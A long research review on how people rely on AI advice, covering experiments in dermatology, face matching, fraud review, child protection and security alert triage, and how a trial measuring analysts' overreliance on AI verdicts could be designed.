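An analyst who knows the company's network can check the easier explanation of the Singapore sign-in in a couple of minutes. A new recruit may not know what a normal VPN record looks like, and so can judge only whether the explanation sounds sensible. The explanation's effect may also depend on whether readers have made up their minds before reading it.

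Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both ideas with photographs of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Three groups took part:

| | People | Task | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 623 | Decide whether a mole is harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer | 83% |
| Primary care physicians | 153 | Type in the three likeliest diagnoses | about 79% |
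| Medical students | 320 | Same as the physicians | about 79% |

Each person judged 12 images and saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms:

- the prediction and the AI's confidence, with no explanation
- the prediction with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it
- the prediction with similar images
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that could read images

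Xu and colleagues also randomised when people saw the AI's prediction. Some gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. Others saw the prediction from the start, then reviewed their answer with the prediction hidden.

GPT-4V was given another AI's predicted diagnosis, right or wrong, and had to justify it in a short list of reasons. The prompt told it to say nothing else, which left little room to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

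### Laypeople: a bigger gain and a bigger loss

Laypeople who judged the images first were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction. Written explanations changed their accuracy most, in both directions:

| Change in accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
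| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The AI was right on ten of every 12 images, so the net effect was:

0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points

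This matches the difference between the averages in the last column (7.7 minus 4.8). With an AI that was right only half the time, the same two effects would have lowered accuracy by about a point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the AI's wrong answers did more harm than its right answers did good, and that people improved only because the researchers had trained a very good model.

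The 2.9 points could be chance (p = 0.10). There is stronger evidence that written explanations made people defer to the AI more. The total swing, which measures deference by adding the gain when the AI was right to the loss when it was wrong, was 11.3 points larger with explanations (p = 0.03). Discernment fell by only about 1.7 points, so the explanations had little effect on which predictions people followed.

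Across all four displays, nearly all the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which was not significant. The AI therefore prevented false alarms but hardly any missed cancers, much as in the phishing trial. Also as in that trial, people would have done better on average by accepting every AI prediction.

Laypeople also seemed unable to judge the quality of the AI's explanations, each of which three dermatologists rated. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, laypeople's accuracy rose about nine points more with written explanations than with similar images. Their scores improved, but they were following predictions supported by poor reasons.

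Most of the misleading explanations cited features that were really there. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A dermatologist would know how much weight to give it, while a layperson who had just read a list of warning signs would probably see only that the mole matched one of them.

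### Physicians: resistance or reluctance

The physicians had a much harder task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points without an explanation, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with a written explanation. The journal version gives the same figures for the best and worst displays (25.8 and 17.7 points), according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

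Written explanations ranked last for physicians and first for laypeople. But physicians' average score was only 8.1 points lower with written explanations than with the prediction alone, and the difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Zewe's statement that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is true of the averages, but repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order.

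When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice. Expertise may protect them, but accuracy is a poor test here because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time can't get much less accurate. A physician who swapped their own wrong diagnosis for the AI's would get the same score. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would be a better test.

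The physicians also resisted good advice. Even with AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. So when the AI was right, physicians put its diagnosis first in at most 42% of cases. They often added it lower down, since 60% of their lists included the right diagnosis somewhere. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

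Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians. With them, the more confident physicians were also more often right (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). A team could use confidence ratings like these to decide which cases need a second opinion. But the reported p-value implies that the higher correlation is based on only about 26 physicians.

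The medical students are a better comparison group for the physicians than the laypeople are. The laypeople did a different task, so comparing them with the physicians can't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues labelled people "deferential" if they got at least some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment for background, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential. People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less.

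This measure does not fully separate deference from ignorance. Each physician saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong, and someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would have roughly a three-in-four chance of failing all of them. The same problem affects the finding that people labelled deferential were less accurate before they saw any AI advice (65.8% among laypeople, compared with 72.5% for the others). Less able people may be easier to mislead, but they would be more likely to get this label even if they were not.

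### Seeing the AI's prediction first

Showing the AI's prediction before people had made their own judgement generally increased the share of deferential people:

| Increase when the AI came first, in percentage points | Laypeople | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 9.7 | −0.2 |
| With heat map | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| With similar images | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| With written explanation | 7.4 | 12.1 |

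These figures are adjusted for people's backgrounds. The largest increase, among physicians with written explanations, was 19 points before adjustment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

None of the eight increases is significant by itself. The four results for laypeople are so similar that combining them would probably give a significant increase. Combining the physicians' results probably would not, because the experiment averaged only 19 physicians per combination of display and order.

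The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, with gaps of at most about half a point for laypeople and two points for physicians. People could have deferred more to the AI without losing accuracy, because it was usually right. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The accuracy figures do not support such a strong claim, though a hospital might still prefer that order if the AI's mistakes are unusually dangerous.

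The physicians whose accuracy held up against wrong predictions had written down their own diagnosis before they saw the predictions. In a triage product, analysts often see the verdict as soon as they open the item, so they may not resist errors as well as those physicians did.

### Showing the AI only when it disagrees

An alternative is to hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has decided, and then show it only if the two disagree. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 members of the public, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

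| Errors per 100 pairs | First decision, before any advice | Final decision, AI shown only if it disagreed | AI shown with the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 9.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| AI wrong, person wrong | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Total | 11.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Total errors did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice. The AI alone would have made 7.5 errors, so people who saw only the disagreements did slightly better.

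Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while making people reject more correct advice. The table shows the opposite for final decisions. Compared with people who saw every prediction, those who saw only disagreements were wrong significantly less often when the AI was right and significantly more often when the AI was wrong.

The conclusion is based only on the pairs where people saw advice. When the AI's advice appears only after a disagreement, everyone who sees it has already chosen a different answer, so they follow it less than people who see it every time. If a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person isn't prompted to reconsider. This happened with about a quarter of the AI's wrong predictions.

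Letting people ask for advice worked no better. In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's prediction. They pressed it for 27% of pairs and were about as accurate overall as when they saw every prediction. When they asked, they tended to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

### Forcing a first judgement

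Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

The best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. It also found a trade-off between how well people did and how much they liked and trusted the system. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. As Kokje and colleagues point out, the study combined the results for several forcing functions, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked.

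Later results are less encouraging. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, as in the face-matching experiment, but they treated the advice very differently:

| Among people who had already decided | Face matching | Diabetes meals |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 16% | 46% |
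| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 59% | 42% |

A first judgement gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they also need a way to decide between the two. In face matching, they could look at the photographs again. Choosing a suitable meal for someone with diabetes takes knowledge that many people lack, so looking again may not have helped them much. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the AI's accuracy, which was about 78% for the meals.

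Chen and colleagues then gave each person one of six further aids. Showing how confident the AI was improved accuracy. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve it, nor did asking people for feedback. Only 18 people tried each aid.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people with a low need for cognition. The review *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made people defer to the AI more.

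Forcing functions also take time and irritate users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Analysts who dislike having to give their own answer first can defeat the requirement by typing anything to reach the AI's verdict.

In the earlier queue of ten five-minute items an hour, a forced first judgement that added 30 seconds per item would raise the average wait from 25 minutes to about an hour. Adding a full minute would leave the analyst no spare time, and the backlog would keep growing. A security team might therefore reserve the step for alerts where a missed attack would be especially damaging.

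### Does expertise protect in general?

Other experiments with professionals give mixed results. In the phishing trial, analysts missed the seeded attack far more often when they saw the agent's wrong verdict. Experts and volunteers at MIT Solve responded to the AI's recommendations in similar ways. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons overruled most of the AI's wrong diagnoses, but those given a list of five possible diagnoses overruled few.

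Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which doctors outside dermatology followed wrong AI advice. They also compare their results with a skin diagnosis experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. An AI with 84% accuracy narrowed that gap, but one with 47% accuracy widened it. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt more of an AI's mistakes when it is less accurate, especially on difficult images.

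Specialists may get more from explanations than general physicians do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports an experiment with 76 dermatologists, whose balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the same people worked under both conditions, practice may also have contributed if the explanations came second.

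Expertise can help only if analysts use it. As a simple model, suppose some analysts investigate an item properly while the rest accept the AI's verdict. The chance of catching a wrong verdict is then:

chance of catching the error = share who investigate × chance of catching it unaided

The phishing analysts caught the seeded attack 83% of the time without the agent's verdict and 54% of the time with it. Under the model, about 65% of those who saw the verdict investigated properly (0.54/0.83). Perfect analysts who investigated equally often would raise the catch rate to 65%, while getting everyone to investigate would raise it to 83% without any improvement in skill. The model is a simplification, since an analyst can investigate half-heartedly, but in this case attention seems to have been a bigger problem than ability.

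### Losing skill after long use

Analysts' ability could become the bigger problem if years of working with AI made them worse at judging items unaided. In the model above, if their chance of catching the attack without AI fell from 83% to 60%, the catch rate with AI would fall from 54% to 39%. The loss might go unnoticed, because analysts who mostly accept an accurate AI's verdicts would still be accurate overall.

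There is little direct evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, argues that people who let AI reason for them miss the mental effort that builds and maintains expertise. It cites a study of 666 people from the general population, in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. AI use may have lowered their scores, or people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more.

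The review also describes an experiment in which people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or from memory. Those who used the language model showed signs of "cognitive debt", the later harm from relying on a tool instead of thinking. Writing an essay is quite different from classifying an alert, and neither study tested whether experienced professionals had become less accurate at their own work.

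A security team could check for skill loss by hiding the verdict on a random tenth of alerts until the analyst has decided, and tracking analysts' accuracy on those alerts over time. If a full investigation takes ten minutes and working with the AI takes four, this would add an average of 36 seconds per alert. It would also keep analysts in practice and give them a chance to catch the AI's mistakes by reaching their own decision before seeing its verdict.

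## Studies of working analysts, and what a decisive trial would need

Outside medicine, few experiments besides the phishing trial have tested AI advice on people doing triage as part of their job. The closest studies are from computer security, fraud review and child protection. They are hard to compare because some measured whether decisions were right, while others measured speed, trust, opinions or later harm.

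### Explanations in security work

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display:

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Trust (0–100) |
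|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 54 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 63 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 71 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 78 |

People decided fastest with written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted those reasons uncritically. No group worked without AI or with only the AI's verdict, so the study can rank the displays but can't show that any of them helped. Rajhans also doesn't report how accurate the AI was on its own. If it was right more than 82% of the time, the best display may just have made people copy the AI more often.

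The ranking is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. With four alerts per display, a person can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and chance alone would typically scatter the scores by around 20 points. The reported test result implies an implausibly small scatter of about 9 points. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

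Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant that selects the most relevant evidence about an alert and charts the kinds of attack that evidence points to, but does not recommend a verdict. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified network alerts. They were right 65.4% of the time with all the evidence and 86.5% of the time with the assistant's selection, and their time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. The assistant's own classifications were right 75% of the time.

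This looks like the complementarity that does not appear in most experiments, but the evidence comes from very few alerts. Each person judged four per condition, so the gain was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from a single type of alert that was also difficult for the AI and that nobody got right unaided. The assistant's 75% accuracy on its own was measured on only 12 alerts. When people could switch between the selection and the full evidence, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%, though this condition always came last and they may have been tired.

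Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners but didn't measure their decisions, so the interviews are evidence about perceptions only. In almost every interview, overreliance got the highest rating of the five risks discussed. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a language model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue, habit and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could check verdicts, but one engineer had noticed that a model's reasoning could sound right when its answer was wrong.

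One of the managers described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Anyone who works there would recognise the backups. Analysts cannot use this kind of local knowledge on simulated alerts, yet it may be their main advantage over the AI. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate how many of the AI's mistakes analysts would catch at work.

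*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a tool built inside a working security centre. The tool gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst makes the decision. Experienced analysts had it for the last four months of the study and chose when to use it. Four months is far longer than any laboratory session, but voluntary use makes comparisons difficult. If analysts used the tool mostly for routine alerts, their work would look faster and more accurate with it even if it didn't help.

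### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three professional fraud analysts as they reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model had rated neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanations came from three standard programs and listed the six facts that most affected the score.

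*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same three analysts, under conditions closer to their job. Fraud made up half of the 2021 sample but 15% of the new one, which matched the real rate. Analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers also added placebo explanations, which listed random or irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

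| | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds | 2022 accuracy | 2022 seconds | 2022 fraud caught | 2022 revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 49% | 9.5% |
| With score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 49% | 8.9% |
| With score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 38–41% | 9.7–11.6% |
| With score and placebo | – | – | 81–83% | 56–62 | 30–39% | 9.0–9.7% |

In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts worse, and explanations seemed to reverse part of the decline. Jesus and colleagues reported that this improvement was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. In 2022, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down, significantly for two of the three programs, and did not improve their decisions. Yet analysts were sure of 27–36% of their decisions with explanations,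 compared with 24% with the score alone.

The artificial fraud rate explains part of the change. Analysts approved most purchases in both experiments, which works better when 15% of purchases are fraudulent than when half are. If the 2021 analysts had made errors at the same rates on fraudulent and legitimate purchases in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with details only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. The groups given explanations would have been the most accurate, contrary to the paper's finding that analysts decided best without any AI. The fraud rate does not explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other, which could be due to chance, practice or different expectations.

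Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job. Someone who approved every purchase in 2022 would have been 85% accurate, more than any of the groups, while catching no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as 3.75 times as costly as a wrongly blocked sale of the same value. If all purchases had been worth the same, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than any group lost.

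The time saved by the score needs a similar correction. The averages include ten minutes of a senior colleague's time for each purchase an analyst passed to them. The score mainly made analysts more willing to decide for themselves. They passed on 2.2% of purchases with the score and 5.9% without it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

The stages always came in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the speed-up with the score. Practice is less likely to explain the slowdown with explanations, which came later. The experiment was too small to show that explanations were harmless. Each group had only about 75 frauds, so a drop from 49% caught to 39% could be due to chance or could be a serious loss. The explanations were also lists of facts, not the paragraphs that language models write.

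### A bare score in child protection

A much larger trial tested an AI score without any explanation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

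Children in households with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), although the number of investigations was about the same. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions when it was available. The researchers randomised availability and compared all households with a score available to all those without, so the teams' choice of which scores to look up didn't bias the comparison.

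The teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. The score summarised a family's history with social services but left out the new allegation, which the workers could see. Their notes suggest that with the history already summarised, they spent more of the discussion on what had changed in the family. The score and the workers' judgement each drew on information the other lacked, whereas in many laboratory tasks the person and the AI judge the same facts.

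Grimon and Mills measured harm to children, which matters more than accuracy but can't replace it here. Nobody knows what would have happened to an uninvestigated child if someone had visited, so the researchers can't mark each decision right or wrong or count how often a team followed a misleading score. For legal and practical reasons, they also couldn't let the algorithm alone decide for some families. They estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have, but the estimate relies on modelling, not random assignment. The trial shows that professionals can benefit from a score without an explanation, but it is still unknown whether an explanation would have made the score more or less helpful.

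### What 99.7% agreement means

Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* describes 2026 customer trials of triage software from the vendor Stellar Cyber. Over 124 days, the software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, or 64% of its verdicts, and passed on 1,875 as real threats. It reportedly saved each analyst 19 minutes an hour. Its verdicts matched those of people 99.7% of the time.

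If an AI closes all 10,000 alerts in a queue and 30 of them are attacks, it misses every attack but still agrees on 9,970 alerts, or 99.7%, with an analyst who never makes a mistake.

Stellar Cyber's software did flag threats, but the agreement figure can't show how good it was. The published counts imply about 12,600 verdicts, so a 0.3% disagreement rate is about 38 disagreements. These might all have been trivial disputes about labels, or they might all have been missed attacks. The software and the analyst could also have both missed attacks among the verdicts they agreed on.

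Agreement is even less informative if analysts see the verdict before they decide, because the agreement rate rises when the verdict leads more of them to accept the tool's mistakes. Help Net Security reports no independent check of which verdicts were right.

People can also agree with each other mostly by chance. When the fraud analysts in the 2021 experiment had the score, they agreed on 63% of the purchases that all of them reviewed. They approved about 77% of purchases, and two people who each approved that share at random would agree 65% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, was therefore about zero (−0.02).

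### The missing trial

Bono separated the queue order from the verdict, and Lane and colleagues separated the verdict from its explanation. A decisive trial would do both at once, and add filtering, with a factorial design. Each analyst gets one version of every feature, chosen at random:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Queue order | Order of arrival, or the AI's order |
| Filtering | None, or the AI closes what it judges harmless |
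| AI information on screen | None, a bare verdict, or a verdict with an explanation |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Each analyst counts towards several comparisons, which reduces the number of analysts needed. To measure the effect of sorting, for example, researchers compare everyone who had the AI's order with everyone who didn't, whatever was on their screens. Testing whether explanations work differently in a sorted queue requires a larger sample, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

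Filtering complicates the design because analysts can't catch an attack if the filter has already closed its alert. Only the unfiltered groups can show whether explanations help analysts reject a wrong verdict of "not malicious". The filtered groups show what analysts achieve with the time they save. New alerts therefore have to keep arriving, or analysts with a filter will finish early.

The bare-verdict group also needs the same access to the original records as the group that sees explanations. Otherwise a benefit from convenient links could look like a benefit from written reasons. If the product's explanations contain links, the researchers could give the same links to the bare-verdict group.

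The AI-alone baseline needs no extra analysts. If researchers know the right answers, they only have to score the AI's verdicts on the same alerts. They could mix old, thoroughly investigated alerts into the live queue and seed errors only among those, so that a missed seeded attack does no damage.

The researchers should decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error before the trial starts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use such weights to recommend which alerts to investigate, much like the earlier break-even rule for closing an item. They tested displays based on such recommendations by applying fixed decision rules to recorded network traffic. They have also designed a study with people, which would be needed to find out whether analysts follow such displays.

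The participants should be professionals working on their own organisation's alerts, so they can use their local knowledge. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure while varying the reasoning, sources and confidence they see. Their interviewees saw a conflict, because language models seem most useful to juniors but some thought only experts could reliably spot the models' mistakes.

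### How many seeded errors it would take

In the phishing trial, 46% of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the seeded attack. Suppose a better explanation would cut this to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many observations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is 0.46 and p2 is 0.36, so n = 7.84 × 0.479 / 0.01, or about 375. A slightly more exact formula gives about 380. The phishing trial had one seeded false negative for each of the 56 analysts who saw verdicts. With two groups of 56, researchers could reliably detect only a fall from 46% to about 22%.

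Giving each analyst several seeded errors reduces the number of analysts needed, but not in proportion. A careless analyst will tend to miss several, so ten observations of one person are worth less than one observation each of ten people. If r is the correlation between two results from the same analyst and m is the number of errors each one sees, the number of analysts per group is:

analysts = 380 × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

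The table assumes a correlation of 0.1, that one in 100 "not malicious" verdicts is wrong, and that an analyst reviews 48 of these verdicts a day at ten minutes each:

| Seeded errors per analyst | Analysts per group | Verdicts each must review | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 106 | 500 | 10 |
| 10 | 72 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 20 | 55 | 2,000 | 42 |

The unfiltered half of the trial would need about 72 analysts for each of the three screen displays, or roughly 216 people for a month. That is more than the phishing trial's 167, but could still be feasible, especially if several companies took part. Each group would need at least 38 analysts, however many errors each person saw.

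Errors were more common than that in the phishing trial, and Bono told analysts that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, so they had reason to expect some errors. Analysts might do worse if errors were rarer and nobody had told them how many to expect.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Bono created false negatives by changing the verdict on attacks that the AI had correctly flagged and attaching a generic justification that fitted a harmless email of the same type. This tests analysts on attacks that are easy for the AI. Its real mistakes are probably on harder cases, where people also struggle, and come with explanations written for each email. A better trial would include some of the AI's past mistakes, with the explanations it gave at the time. It would also need many different mistakes, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusually convincing explanations.

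### Weeks of use

A month-long trial can also show how behaviour changes with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They separate four effects. Suppose that in the eighth week of a trial, researchers give analysts attacks that the AI judges harmless:

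| Analyst's experience | Attacks caught in week eight |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Gets the AI for the first time that week | 70% |
| Has had the AI for all eight weeks | 50% |
| Had the AI for seven weeks, then lost it | 75% |

The immediate effect is −10 points, the difference between new users and people who have never had the AI. The habituation effect is −20 points, the further loss after weeks of use. Together they make up the global effect of −30 points. The skilling effect, the change in people's ability to work without the AI after using it, is −5 points. A one-hour experiment would detect only the immediate loss of 10 points. Such a short experiment could also make a useful tool look harmful if people need a few weeks to learn it.

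Many trials switch the AI on and off at random for each decision. This gives the wrong estimate of the effect of always having the AI if recent use changes how people respond to it. Suppose that showing the AI's verdict raises agreement by 10 points, plus 20 points multiplied by the share of recent decisions made with AI. People who always have the AI will agree with it 30 points more often. In a trial that shows the verdict for half the decisions, that share is about 0.5, so the measured effect is only about 20 points.

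The child protection trial may have a version of this problem, since the same workers handled families with and without scores. The trial would have understated the benefit if workers learned something from the scores that they then used for every family, and overstated it if they grew less careful when a score was missing.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some analysts always have the AI and some never do, while others start or stop using it on different dates. Eight weekly periods require 16 schedules (always, never, seven starting dates and seven stopping dates), so the trial needs at least 16 analysts and in practice many more. Because fewer analysts always or never have the AI, the comparison between those two groups becomes less precise. Combining all 16 schedules with all 12 versions of the screen and queue would be unmanageable, so it would be more practical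 to stagger the dates only for analysts with bare or explained verdicts.

Long experiments may also create some of the overreliance they measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 members of the public read 50 short biographies and choose each person's profession. An AI suggested an answer and was wrong once in every five biographies. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the estimated share accepting a wrong suggestion rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

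The researchers suspected fatigue, so they had other participants do the biographies in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. This made no clear difference, though people found so many sessions annoying. Growing trust in the AI could equally explain the trend. The experiment had only 47 people split among four groups, too few to show which explanation is right.

A security analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert makes about 50 decisions in a day, so a triage trial should measure the effect of fatigue over a run of that length. For a doctor who consults an AI twice a day, the same run would be artificial, and fatigue would distort the results. Professionals may take longer to tire of the task than members of the public hurrying through biographies for a voucher. Researchers could place seeded errors at random points in each shift and compare how analysts handle the early and late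 ones.

### Newer models and rarer mistakes

Most experiments with written explanations used GPT-4, GPT-4o or an older model. Their findings about people are the most likely to hold for newer models. Checking a claim will still take effort, people will still miss rare targets, and busy analysts will still be tempted to accept a plausible paragraph. The effect sizes are less likely to hold, because they also depend on how often the AI is wrong and what its mistakes look like.

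*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, suggests that misses have become rare. An agent recognised 461 of 475 real threats (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). According to the paper, experienced human analysts usually recognise 85–90% of real threats and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from general operating data rather than the same cases, so the comparison is rough.

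Suppose an older agent misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and analysts catch half of those, so 100 get through. A newer agent with 97.1% recall misses 29. Even if its mistakes are so hard to spot that analysts catch only three, 26 get through. The organisation is far safer, but its analysts now stop three attacks instead of 100. That weakens the case for having them check every "not malicious" verdict, unless the three are very serious.

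False alarms are still common. If one alert in 100 were a real threat, the *SIR-Bench* agent would flag about 27 harmless alerts for every attack. Analysts would still have many "malicious" verdicts to check, and a good explanation could help them dismiss the false alarms quickly without also dismissing the attack.

Explanations from newer models could make the remaining errors easier or harder to find. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write justifications that made mistakes harder to spot. But a newer model may also be better at finding the decisive record and linking to it, which would make its verdicts easier to check. An experiment with GPT-4 can't show which effect is stronger in newer models.

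Rare errors also make the trial harder to run. In the queue with one real threat in 100, only about one in 2,500 of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong. An analyst reviewing 48 of these verdicts a day would take about two years to see ten errors. Researchers would have to seed errors more often than they occur in practice, which may keep analysts unusually alert. They could use two rates, such as one in 50 and one in 200, and see how much the catch rate drops as errors become rarer. If it drops steeply, the results at either rate will be too optimistic for the real queue.

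Two years is also longer than a model stays current. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, so the vendor would have to freeze it or the researchers would have to analyse each version separately. After an update, the researchers could run the new model on the same past alerts, collect its mistakes and explanations, and test whether analysts still catch as many of the mistakes.
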